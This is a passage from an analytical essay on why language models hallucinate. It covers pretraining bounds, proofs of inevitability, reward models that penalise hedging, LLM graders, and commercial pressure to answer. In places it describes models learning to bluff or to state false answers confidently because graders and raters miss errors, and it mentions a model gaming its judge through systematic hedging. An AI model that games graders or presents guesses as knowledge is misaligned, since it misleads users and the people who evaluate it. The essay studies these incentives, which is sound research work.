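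However, the same late repetition increased hallucination in both GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots. Only repetition early in training helped them, reducing hallucination by 8 to 10 per cent. Repetition at both stages helped none of the four models.

Miao and Kearns suggest that repetition works by making a model overconfident about some of the facts it knows, so that it states those facts more often and makes fewer doubtful claims. That lowers the share of false statements in free writing, but it doesn't help a user who asks about a fact that wasn't repeated. The researchers warn that such a model might keep bringing up the repeated facts.

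This is good evidence that hallucination is associated with rare facts in small, controlled models, but weaker evidence about frontier models, which are trained on far more varied text. The published paper lists its reviewers as "A.K." of OpenAI and "S.S.V." of Georgia Tech. These match the initials and employers of Kalai and Vempala, who were well qualified to check the work but had a stake in it.

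### Errors that missing facts don't explain

Book and article references are a difficult case for the singleton theorem. Authors publicize their work, so a typical reference appears on web pages, in CVs and in other papers, and its singleton rate should be low. Yet language models often invent references. Kalai and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only a lower bound on errors, and suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than a database would. That is plausible, but it means that the singleton rate doesn't explain one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Naboulsi found that fabricated citations became far more common after post-training, which suggests that pretraining isn't the only cause.

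Kalai and colleagues treat unreliable storage as one example of a weak model, meaning one that can't represent the task well or hasn't learned to. Their simplest example is a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. Whether the text is "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", the model predicts the next word from "out of" alone. It therefore gives "her mind" and "his mind" the same probabilities in both cases. If the two sentences are equally common, at least half of its completions will be wrong, however much text it is trained on.

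Modern models have blind spots of this kind too. When Kalai and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the question told it to answer only if it knew. The model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons at length before answering, spells the word out and reliably finds one D. It needs no extra facts to do this, because the word is in the question.

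Pretraining can also produce errors in other ways:

- The corpus may contain falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories, which the model then repeats. Post-training has reduced some of these.
- A question may differ from anything common in the training text. Asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, a model may give the answer to a more familiar question.
- The answer may be too hard to compute. No practical amount of training will let a model decrypt a securely encrypted message without the key, though it can still say that it doesn't know.

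Sometimes a model has the relevant facts and still answers incorrectly. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled one of them out. Across 2,925 questions, eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models chose the wrong scientist between 2.5 and 37.2 per cent of the time. In many of the cases where a model chose wrongly, it answered correctly when the researchers asked about the relevant facts separately.

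Hu and colleagues blame hallucinations on associations that are common in the pretraining text, which can outweigh the decisive detail in a question. Their mathematical model partly assumes this, because it supposes that the rest of the question doesn't change which candidate answer seems more likely. Their experiment is more persuasive, but it counts any wrong choice between two named options as a hallucination, so it concerns errors of reasoning more than the invention of facts. An error penalty would help with such mistakes only if the language model could detect that its reasoning was unreliable.

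### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Several researchers have gone further and claimed to prove that no language model can avoid hallucination. Xu and colleagues did so in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), and Mohsin, Umer and colleagues set out similar proofs in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

One of these proofs adapts Cantor's diagonal argument. It lists all the models in some computable collection and all possible questions. It then defines the "true" answer to question 1 as something other than what model 1 gives, the true answer to question 2 as something other than what model 2 gives, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once.

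The proof is valid, but it has little bearing on factual errors such as wrong birthdays. It defines the true answers solely to contradict the models on its list, and a program outside the list could get every one right. It also counts any output that differs from the defined answer as a hallucination. If model 7 answers question 7 with "I don't know", the proof defines the true answer as something else, so the abstention counts as a hallucination.

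Mohsin and colleagues also claim that each model fails on infinitely many questions, but their printed proof doesn't show this. They choose which model to contradict using the formula k mod (k + 1), which always equals k, so each model is contradicted only once. A schedule that returned to every model infinitely often would repair the proof, so the mistake doesn't affect the larger dispute.

Another proof uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will eventually stop. Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this correctly for every program. So any model that always answers yes or no will be wrong infinitely often. If it were wrong only finitely often, someone could correct those cases with a lookup table, which would solve the problem. But a program can avoid error altogether by running the given program for an hour, then answering "yes" if the given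 program has stopped and "I don't know" otherwise. Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge that a model can refuse to answer, but describe this as revealing its incompleteness.

In *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (2024), Bastounis and colleagues consider an AI that always answers and treats differently worded versions of the same problem alike. They prove that on some problems, including ones in basic arithmetic, it will give plausible wrong answers infinitely often. They conclude that a trustworthy AI with this consistency must be able to say "I don't know", so their theorem supports abstention.

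Kalai and colleagues dispute the general claim that hallucinations are inevitable. Their counterexample is a program that combines a calculator with a database of questions and answers. It would give the chemical symbol for gold, work out 3 + 8, and say "I don't know" to everything it couldn't handle. In OpenAI's post, they write that hallucinations aren't inevitable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

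Most of the disagreement disappears once we compare what each side is talking about.

| Argument | System | What counts as failure | Role of "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining bound | A calibrated pretrained model | A plausible false statement | A valid response |
| Diagonal argument | Every model on a computable list | Any output that differs from a specially constructed truth | Counts as a failure |
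| Halting problem | A program that always answers yes or no | A wrong answer | Not allowed |
| Consistent-reasoning paradox | An AI that always answers and treats rewordings alike | A plausible wrong answer | Not allowed, but recommended |
| Database and calculator | A program with a limited set of answers | A false statement | The response to everything else |

If hallucination means a false statement presented as true, Kalai and his co-authors are right that it isn't inevitable. Their counterexample has fairly limited practical value, though, because nobody would pay for a chatbot that could give only a fixed list of answers. It doesn't show how much useful information a broad assistant would have to withhold to avoid false statements. That depends on how well models can identify the questions they can't answer correctly, which none of these proofs addresses.

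### What is left for scoring to change

The model described earlier has never seen the answers to 20 per cent of the birthday questions it faces. No scoring method can supply those dates, but a search engine might find some of them.

On questions like these, binary scoring offers almost no reward for guessing, so pretraining explains the false dates better than the scoring incentive does. But binary scoring doesn't discourage the guesses either. An error penalty gives developers a reason to remove the tendency to guess that models acquire in pretraining.

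A model that remembered every birthday in its training data and abstained on the rest could avoid errors despite the pretraining bound. Suppose the corpus always states a birthday and never says "I don't know". All of the model's answers exceed the probability threshold, but only 80 per cent of the corpus does, because the model assigns no probability to the unseen birthdays. Its miscalibration is therefore 20 points, which cancels the 20 per cent singleton rate and reduces the lower bound on errors to zero. The model is badly calibrated relative to the corpus, but it has the behavioral calibration that Kalai and colleagues want, because it answers what it knows and abstains otherwise.

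Ordinary pretraining favours a model that would guess over one that would say "I don't know", even though it involves no benchmark or grader. When the next document states an unfamiliar person's birthday, a model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates has a loss of about 5.9. A model that puts 99 per cent on "I don't know" and spreads the rest evenly over the dates has a loss of about 10.5.

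In an interview with IBM Think, Vempala suggested that the pretraining objective could be changed to penalize "I don't know" less than a wrong prediction. He warned that this might have "other undesirable consequences", because researchers don't fully understand why the standard objective works so well for generating whole documents. A change meant to reduce false birthdays could make the model worse at other tasks. If that risk is real, developers have good reason to leave pretraining alone and teach models to abstain during post-training, when they can reward something other than the most likely next word.

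## The case that raters and graders reward confidence

Much of the reward in post-training depends on which answers people prefer. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters mark down answers that admit uncertainty, so models learn to produce what looks like knowledge. If so, a model could learn to guess even if its developer never looked at a benchmark.

### From a rater's choice to a model's habit

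The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A rater chooses between two answers to the same question, A and B, and the developer fits the reward model's scores, R, to many such choices. The aim is for

1/(1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

to match the probability that a rater prefers A. Further training then makes the assistant more likely to give answers with high scores. A variant called direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant on the raters' choices without a separate reward model.

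Suppose raters compare two answers to each of 100 questions about the birthdays of obscure engineers. One answer gives a date and the other says "I don't know". Only one of the dates is right. With a few minutes for each question, the raters identify 33 of the 99 wrong dates. In the other 67 comparisons, they choose the date because it addresses the question and "I don't know" doesn't. A reward model fitted to these choices would score a date about 0.7 higher than an abstention, since ln(67/33) ≈ 0.7, and training would teach the assistant to supply dates.

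Under binary scoring, the same 100 guesses would earn a single point. Raters' preferences can therefore strongly reward guessing on questions where benchmarks hardly reward it. In this example, that happens even if raters don't like confidence, because they can't check the answer.

### What raters and reward models prefer

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) looked for a bias against doubt in four comparison datasets used to train an openly available reward model. Hedges such as "I'm not sure, maybe" appeared in 5.02 per cent of the rejected texts and 4.47 per cent of the chosen ones. In pairwise comparisons, hedged text won 9 per cent less often than plain text. But emphatic phrases such as "I'm 100% certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95 per cent against 2.72 per cent. The raters seem to have disliked doubt without favouring displays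 of certainty.

The difference is small and may partly reflect the quality of the answers. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of how language models word their mistakes, found that 64.0 per cent of hedged answers and 40.2 per cent of unhedged ones were wrong. A rater who cared only about accuracy would therefore also reject hedged answers more often.

Zhou and colleagues then tested the reward model with questions about capital cities. It gave plain wording an average score of 4.03, emphatic wording 0.82 and hedged wording −1.86. If the formula above applies, the 5.9-point gap between plain and hedged wording means that plain wording would win more than 99 per cent of comparisons, so the reward model had greatly exaggerated a mild human preference. However, the researchers scored openings such as "I think it's" without an answer. Raters would rarely have judged such fragments, so the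 size of the gap is hard to trust.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They took answers from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and attached a random confidence rating to each, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). They then compared how reward models scored the high- and low-confidence versions of the same answer. Both a conventional reward model and a DPO-trained model consistently favoured the high rating, whether the answer was good or bad. Only the rating differed between versions, so answer quality can't explain the preference.

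The bias has survived in newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers to four sets of questions on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. A good reward model should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer last. All five instead favoured plain wrong answers over hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6 per cent.

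Fein and colleagues reduced this bias without retraining the reward models. They measured the average difference between a model's internal activity on hedged and unhedged versions of the same answers, then removed that component from the activity before the model produced its score. Afterwards, each reward model tended to score unhedged wording higher on questions where it had ranked the answers correctly, and hedged wording higher where it had ranked them wrongly. The models evidently contained some information about their own reliability that the bias against hedging had masked.

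Head-to-head votes show people's preferences more directly. On Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site ranks models by these votes. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) estimated how strongly the votes favoured various traits, with positive scores for traits that voters favoured. Confident statements scored 0.10, while refusing to answer and admitting limits or uncertainty each scored −0.05. Structured formatting (0.17) and length (0.16) had larger effects, and voters favoured factual correctness (0.11) about as much as confidence.

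The evidence of bias is therefore strong for reward models and weaker for the people whose choices they are trained to predict. None of these studies showed human raters the same answer with and without a hedge, as Leng and Fein did with reward models. The studies also mostly tested hedged answers. Only the Chatbot Arena figures cover refusals, and a model may refuse because a request seems dangerous rather than because it lacks the answer.

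### Whether preference training makes models overconfident

Zhou and colleagues compared versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 from different stages of training. Before RLHF, the models used more hedges than emphatic phrases, and afterwards the pattern reversed. Leng and colleagues found a similar shift when they asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on common-sense questions. Two models gave a spread of ratings before preference training and mostly high ones after it.

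More confidence need not mean worse calibration, though. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse, but their results for Llama3-8B mostly show the opposite. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, fell in nine of twelve comparisons, three of which are in the table. The last column adds accuracy and calibration error, which gives the model's average stated confidence if the model was overconfident throughout.

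| Llama3-8B, before and after RLHF | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics), with reasoning | 54.8% → 73.9% | 43.7 → 25.7 points | 98.5% → 99.6% |
| CommonsenseQA, direct answers | 71.8% → 76.4% | 20.8 → 17.3 points | 92.6% → 93.7% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), direct answers | 41.1% → 46.5% | 46.1 → 42.5 points | 87.3% → 89.0% |

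In each case the model became slightly more confident and considerably more accurate. Its stated confidence in its mathematics was already almost complete before RLHF, when it was getting nearly half the problems wrong, so this round of preference training can't have created its overconfidence. The other model, Mistral-7B, changed little, and its calibration error rose somewhat more often than it fell.

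Leng and colleagues' repairs give better evidence that rewards matter, because they changed the reward and watched what happened. One method gave the reward model extra examples, in which a good answer deserved a high confidence rating and a bad answer a low one. The other left the reward model alone and added a correction to its score:

2 × (score − recent average) × (confidence − 0.5).

When an answer scores one point below the recent average, the assistant loses a further 0.8 points if it claimed 90 per cent confidence and gains 0.8 if it claimed 10 per cent. On CommonsenseQA, this adjustment cut Llama3-8B's calibration error from 17.3 points under ordinary RLHF to 4.6, with almost no change in accuracy. The model's score on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult technical requests, fell from 14.6 to 13.7.

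This is close to the experiment that Naboulsi's study of invented citations lacked. But Leng and colleagues measured stated confidence, and they didn't test whether the assistant invented fewer facts or abstained more often. Their correction also uses the reward model's score to measure quality, so it still rewards the assistant for expressing confidence in a false answer if the answer is polished enough to score well.

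The 2023 GPT-4 charts mentioned earlier, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, also show worse calibration after reinforcement learning. They compare the probability the model gave to options A, B, C and D with how often each was right.

The charts compare only two versions of the model, so they can't show which part of post-training caused the damage. To separate the effects of example answers, human preferences and automatic checks, OpenAI would have had to add them one at a time. Raters are only one of several possible causes. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that fine-tuning models to reason can make them worse at abstaining, and that kind of training need not involve raters.

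Reinforcement learning could also have this effect when the grader is an automatic checker or a rater with no bias towards confidence. Suppose a model gives option B a probability of 60 per cent, and B is right 60 per cent of the time. If choosing B earns the highest average reward, training may push its probability up to 95 per cent. The model still chooses B and is right just as often, but it is now badly calibrated.

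Preference training (both RLHF and DPO) has also helped reduce the conspiracy theories and misconceptions that models repeat from their training text. Raters can often recognize or look up a well-known falsehood, which they can't do with an obscure engineer's birthday. We might therefore expect preference training to remove familiar errors and leave, or even encourage, errors that are hard to check.

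### How people use answers that express doubt

If people simply disliked uncertainty, a model that expressed it would be of little use to them. Zhou and colleagues used a game to test whether they do, in which an AI system called Marvin answered questions about little-known capital cities. They first showed 25 people only the opening words of Marvin's answers. The participants relied on emphatic openings and plain statements about 90 per cent of the time, and on hedged openings about 10 per cent of the time. An answer with no hedge therefore came across as confident. This matters because 75.3 per cent of the wrong answers in *Wrong with Confidence* had no hedge.

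Three more groups of 25 people then played 50 rounds each, learning after every round whether Marvin had been right. They earned a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and earned nothing for looking the answer up. A model is scored the same way under an error penalty of one point.

With one group, Marvin hedged only when he was wrong, and the players made the right decision 97 per cent of the time. With another, he gave five wrong answers confidently during the first 20 rounds. Those players made the right decision in 76 per cent of the early rounds and only 86 per cent of the later ones, even though Marvin by then hedged only when he was wrong. With the last group, he hedged five correct answers early on. Those players did worse at first, at 66 per cent, but reached 98 per cent in the later rounds.

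Needless hedging therefore did more harm in the short run, but false confidence did more lasting harm. The figures somewhat overstate how well people did, because the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove careless ones. Even so, people clearly can make good use of doubt when it is accurate. The players had points at stake and soon learned the truth, while a rater may have neither advantage. Someone who benefits from "I'm not sure" when acting on answers might therefore still reject it when rating them.

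Hedging can make people reject correct answers when the hedges are imperfectly placed. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people worked with an AI system and chose whether to accept its answers. When hedges appeared on exactly the wrong answers, acceptance of those answers fell from 59 to 34 per cent, while acceptance of correct answers barely changed. In another version, the system placed hedges using an estimate of its own uncertainty, and 69 per cent of them fell on wrong answers. Acceptance of hedged wrong answers fell from 57 to 41 per cent, but acceptance of hedged correct answers fell from 87 to 49 per cent.

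The experiment was small, with 36 hedged answers in the first version, and none of the changes in the second was statistically significant. But the accuracy of the hedges was realistic. *Wrong with Confidence* did not ask models to express doubt, and found that 64 per cent of their hedged answers were wrong. If hedges are no better targeted than that, people may be sensible to mark them down as a poor signal. Raising the reward for hedging would then do little good unless models also learned which answers to hedge.

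### When a language model does the grading

Human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers often have a language model grade answers instead. WildBench, the only benchmark in Kalai and colleagues' survey that gives partial credit for abstaining, uses a model to score replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. A response that doesn't meaningfully help the user solve the problem should get 3 or 4, while one that is fair but has problems, such as factual errors or hallucinations, should get 5 or 6. "I don't know" therefore seems to belong in the 3–4 band, below a fair response that contains hallucinations.

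This would encourage guessing more than binary scoring does, because even a model that was certain to be wrong could gain about two points by answering, if the rest of its answer was good enough to count as fair. However, Kalai and colleagues infer this from the rubric's wording and didn't measure how the grader scores abstentions.

A different rubric can rank "I don't know" above a confident but entirely wrong answer. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a five-point honesty scale that gives the first a 3 and the second a 1. A confident answer with minor errors also gets a 3, so small inventions still score as well as admitting ignorance. But the contrast with WildBench shows that much of the problem lies in the grader's instructions, which are easy to rewrite.

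Graders also make mistakes, which are harder to fix. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that language models used as graders sometimes accept long but incorrect solutions to mathematical problems. If a grader accepted just 5 per cent of wrong birthdays, a blind guess would earn about 0.053 points on average instead of 0.003, nearly twenty times as much. The true rate for birthdays is probably lower, since a grader can check the date against the answer key, but bluffing is more likely to succeed in a long argument.

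Graders can also err by rewarding hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, reduces the reward for captions that hedge too much, to stop the model from gaming its judge by hedging systematically. Each hedge beyond an allowance multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges cut it to 61 per cent. Penalising doubt can thus be a deliberate and reasonable choice, because a caption that hedges everything is of little use.

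### Whether fixing the ratings counts as scoring reform

A defender of scoring reform could reply that a rating is just another score, which developers can reform in the same way. Mohsin and colleagues already combine the two explanations, since their diagram of the causes of hallucination shows binary grading as a cause of the overconfidence that RLHF produces. But when a rater compares two answers, "I don't know" can win if the rater prefers it to a false answer, whereas under binary scoring it can at best tie.

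*Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) uses a preference rule like one a reformer would want. A correct answer beats an abstention, an abstention beats a wrong answer, and two abstentions tie. If a win counts as one point and a loss as minus one, the rule is equivalent to an error penalty of one point, with a confidence target of 50 per cent. The study used the rule to compare models with a program that always says "I don't know". A fine-tuned version of the Qwen model won more often than it lost. Fine-tuning helped a Gemma model give more correct answers, but it also added enough errors to shift the balance towards the program.

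The rule works only if someone can tell which answers are wrong. Suppose raters catch a fraction d of wrong answers and mistake the rest for correct ones. A model with probability p of being right then loses a comparison with an abstention only when it is wrong *and* the rater notices, which happens with probability d(1 − p). Under a rule that gives one point for a win and deducts k for a loss, answering pays when

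p > 1 − 1/(d(1 + k)).

With k = 1 and raters who catch every error, the confidence target is 50 per cent, as intended. If they catch three quarters of the errors, the target drops to 33 per cent. If they catch half or fewer, guessing always scores higher on average than abstaining. The raters in the birthday example caught only a third, so telling them to prefer abstentions to wrong answers would not have stopped the assistant from learning to guess.

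A larger penalty could make up for this. If raters catch a third of the errors, deducting five points for each caught error restores the 50 per cent target. But no single penalty will suit every subject, because raters catch more errors about famous people than about obscure ones. They will probably miss the most errors on rare facts, where models are also most likely to invent answers. For such questions, giving raters a reference answer or more time to search may help more than changing the penalty.

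Developers could instead correct the reward model directly, as Leng and Fein did, but they could overcorrect. Fein and colleagues describe this happening with another bias, the one toward long answers. Developers chose training data to remove it, and several newer reward models now penalize length so heavily that they sometimes score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. If developers overcorrected the bias against hedging in the same way, assistants could learn to hedge everything.

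The reply extends the reformers' case to some public rankings. WildBench's maintainers could rewrite its rubric, and RewardBench 2's maintainers could add pairs of answers that test for a bias against expressing doubt. Those pairs might give developers a reason to remove the bias, since Fein and colleagues' correction did not significantly change accuracy on the current benchmark. Chatbot Arena would be harder to reform because its score measures visitors' preferences. To tell voters which answers were false, its operators would need to be able to check answers to whatever visitors chose to ask.

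However, most of the ratings that shape commercial models are private, and the people who run public benchmarks do not control them. If "evaluation scoring" includes these ratings, it includes nearly every reward used in training, and the claim that reforming it would reduce hallucination becomes much less distinctive. The claim also loses its practical appeal, which was that changing a few influential leaderboards might be enough. Even if every leaderboard changed, a company could keep its own reward model the same, particularly if it believed its customers preferred an assistant that always answers.

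## The case that products are under pressure to answer

Wei Xing, an AI researcher at the University of Sheffield, argued in an essay for The Conversation in September 2025, soon after Kalai and colleagues released their preprint, that people used to getting an answer to almost anything would quickly leave ChatGPT if it declined even 30 per cent of queries. A company that knew exactly when its chatbot was guessing could therefore still let it guess, to avoid losing users. "Fixing hallucinations would kill the product," he said in Science's *AI hallucinates because it's trained to fake answers it doesn't know*. His essay also argued that estimating uncertainty takes extra computation, which is expensive for a service that handles millions of queries a day.

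### Where the 30 per cent comes from

Xing presented the figure as a conservative estimate based on the preprint's analysis of uncertainty in training data, but the preprint contains no such estimate. The closest figure is the 20 per cent singleton rate in its birthday example. Kalai and colleagues made up that number to illustrate how often a pretrained model would get birthdays wrong, not how often a finished product should abstain.

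We can't turn a figure like this into an abstention rate for ChatGPT without knowing how often people ask for such facts. Suppose one query in ten is for such a fact, and the model lacks the answer to 30 per cent of those. It would then abstain on 3 per cent of all queries. Requests to rewrite an email, for example, seldom give it a reason to abstain. The rate also depends on the confidence target.

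Xing's worry could still be justified if the figure were much lower, because people may remember the one question in thirty that a chatbot wouldn't answer. But that is a claim about users, and the preprint's mathematics has no bearing on it.

### Whether abstaining drives users away

A company could test whether abstaining drives users away by giving similar users two versions of a chatbot, one more willing to abstain, and counting how many return to each. No AI company appears to have published such a test. Votes on Chatbot Arena slightly favour models that don't refuse, but they show only which of two side-by-side answers people prefer.

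Audits show that chatbots decline to answer less often than they used to. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tests leading chatbots on false claims in the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the share of prompts that got no response fell from 31 per cent to zero, while the share of answers repeating the falsehood rose. The last three rows below are calculated from those figures and assume that all remaining responses debunked the claim.

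| Ten leading chatbots | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no response | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| False, among responses given | 26% | 35% |
| Score per 100 prompts with a penalty of 1 | 33 | 30 |

This looks like the pressure Xing described, but the companies had also connected their chatbots to the web, which allowed the chatbots to respond about recent news. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that web access and a greater readiness to respond made the chatbots more useful for some prompts and more harmful for others. The table supports this, since correct responses rose by 14 points and false ones by 17. With any penalty below about 0.8 of a point per error, the 2025 chatbots score higher. A company could therefore have made the same change believing that it was improving the product.

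The prompts were also unusually hard. NewsGuard put each of ten false claims to the chatbots in a neutral prompt, a leading prompt that assumed the claim was true, and a malicious prompt designed to get around safeguards (Euronews, 2025). More recent results look better. In January 2026, eleven chatbots repeated false claims a little over 28 per cent of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots left false narratives unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. These tests differ too much to show a trend, but they are not evidence that chatbots must become less reliable as they answer more.

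Some products have often declined to answer without obvious commercial harm. The chatbots NewsGuard tested in August 2024 declined 31 per cent of its prompts, almost exactly Xing's figure, and people kept using them, although few users would have asked so many questions of that kind. OpenAI built ChatGPT around the GPT-5 family even though gpt-5-thinking-mini declined about half of SimpleQA's questions. Users who protested when GPT-5 arrived were mainly upset about losing older models they were fond of. Mark Steyvers, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, thought OpenAI could go further. "It's not frequent enough that GPT says 'I don't know'," he told Nature in *Can researchers stop AI making up citations?* (2025).

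This evidence makes it hard to believe that any noticeable increase in abstention would make the product fail. It doesn't show how many users OpenAI would lose by making its models abstain more often, because GPT-5 differed from its predecessor in many other ways.

### What it costs to know when to abstain

Xing's point about computation depends on how a company estimates uncertainty. One way is to ask the model the same question ten times and check whether the answers agree. Disagreement, such as DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Kalai's birthday, suggests uncertainty. This method takes about ten times as much computation as answering once. If a company used it for only a tenth of its queries, total computation would still nearly double, since 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9.

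Other methods require less computation. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that a model's internal activity contains signals about whether its answer is right. A developer can also train a model to abstain in its ordinary reply, and "I don't know" takes less computation to write than an invented biography. In its post about the preprint, OpenAI claimed that being calibrated requires much less computation than being accurate. The need for extra computation is therefore a good objection to repeated sampling, long reasoning and extra searches, but a weak one to abstention itself.

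If a company withdrew a more careful mode because it was slow or expensive, that would be evidence that cost deters companies. OpenAI did something close to this in December 2025. When it launched GPT-5, it added a router to ChatGPT that sent harder queries to slower models that reason before answering. Four months later it removed the router for free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* recounts from a report in WIRED. The router had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent among free users, and from 7 to 24 per cent among Plus subscribers, which made ChatGPT more expensive to run. An unnamed source told WIRED that the router had also reduced daily users, because reasoning could take minutes. OpenAI said it removed the router because users on the free and cheapest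 plans preferred the standard chat experience.

This is the clearest case of a company putting usage and cost ahead of more careful answers, though part of it rests on a single anonymous source. Users reportedly left because they had to wait, and an instant "I don't know" would have avoided both the wait and the cost to OpenAI. The case supports Xing's argument where checking is slow, but it provides little evidence about how users react to answers that express doubt.

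### Competing on capability

A company may also fear that a cautious model will look less capable than its rivals' models. The best evidence would be an internal record of a company rejecting a cautious version because it scored worse on the benchmarks reported at launch, but the public evidence is mostly testimony. IBM Think quotes Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, as saying that external benchmarks push providers to maximize accuracy even if hallucination increases. In Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor, says that developers optimize for speed, user satisfaction, helpfulness and task completion, none of which is the same as truth. Both men know the industry, but Klein co-founded an AI company that competes in it.

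Scoring reform could most directly relieve the commercial pressure to report high benchmark scores when a model launches. If those benchmarks deducted points for errors, a company could advertise a cautious model as the better one. The reform would not address some users' dislike of being told "I don't know".

Some companies already advertise reliability. According to an article from McGill University, the makers of a group of tools for academics and healthcare professionals set their products apart by claiming that they cannot hallucinate citations. One of these tools, Consensus, searches the scientific literature before it uses any AI. The claim may be overstated, since a tool can cite a real paper and still misreport its findings, but the companies evidently expect customers to pay for fewer errors.

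### Buyers who pay for mistakes

Xing made an exception for uses where errors are expensive, such as medical diagnosis and financial trading. The formula for the confidence target shows why. Suppose a correct legal citation saves a lawyer $50 of work, and an invented one that reaches the court costs $5,000 on average. The loss is 100 times the gain, so the lawyer should want the tool to answer only when its confidence is above 99 per cent.

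But suppose the lawyer spends $10 checking every citation and always catches the false ones. A correct citation now saves $40 and a false one wastes $10, so the confidence target falls to 20 per cent. A lawyer who checks may therefore want a tool that guesses fairly freely, while a lawyer who doesn't check most needs it to abstain. Demand for abstention can vary within a profession, and will be weakest among buyers who check.

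Courts have punished lawyers for filing briefs with citations invented by AI. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Penalties have since grown. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that two lawyers were sanctioned more than $110,000 for 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. It also cites a public tracker that had counted 1,598 American cases with AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. Voss identifies neither the lawyers nor the tracker, so these figures deserve some caution. Business clients can also demand refunds. Voss writes that Deloitte's Australian firm refunded part of its fee of about AU$440,000 for a government review that contained fabricated references.

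In these cases the user of the AI system bore the consequences, and its developer didn't. The developer is affected only if users switch to a more reliable product. Often nobody faces consequences. Topaz and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for a study in *The Lancet* and found more than 4,000 fabricated references in almost 3,000 of them, as Fortune (2026) reported. Not all came from AI, and they amount to about one citation in 24,000, but a clinician who relies on one may never find out who made it up. A March 2026 paper cited by Axios found that service workers failed to check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

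On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). The summaries had linked two publishers to scams. According to PPC Land, the court reasoned that the summaries use their own wording and include claims found in no source, and that victims would have no remedy if the law treated the summaries like search results. The court prohibited Google from repeating the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation.

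The ruling is an interim injunction, and Google told Reuters it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules*). A Berlin court reached the opposite conclusion days later, though in a different context, according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*. Even if the Munich ruling stands, those fines apply to repeating particular claims, so Google could comply by blocking those claims without making its system more cautious in general. Broader liability would give companies more reason to abstain on accusations against identifiable people and businesses. It would give them little reason to abstain on birthdays, since few people would sue over a wrong one.

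### The model on the leaderboard and the product people use

A benchmark usually tests a model under fixed conditions, while a customer gets a product built around one or more models. The company adds system instructions, text placed before the user's message, which can change the model's behaviour as much as the instruction to guess changed GPT-5-mini's on SimpleQA. Developers can also discourage guessing or filter out false answers. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) mentions an Anthropic guide that advises developers to let the model answer "I don't know", and filters from Amazon Web Services that the company says block over 75 per cent of hallucinated responses.

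Search can supply a birthday that the model never learned, but it can also lead the model to a propaganda site, as in NewsGuard's audits. A score obtained without search may therefore be too low or too high for a product that uses search.

Default settings determine which model answers a user's question. According to OpenAI's help page for GPT-6, the available models and thinking levels depend on the user's plan, and GPT-5.6 Luna is becoming the default for Free and Go users. Suppose a flagship model gives wrong answers to 5 per cent of questions and the default model to 15 per cent. If the default handles nine queries in ten, users get wrong answers 14 per cent of the time, nearly three times the flagship's rate. Even a reformed leaderboard that ranked the flagship correctly could therefore mislead most users about how often the product gives them wrong answers.

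### Whether buyers could reward reliability

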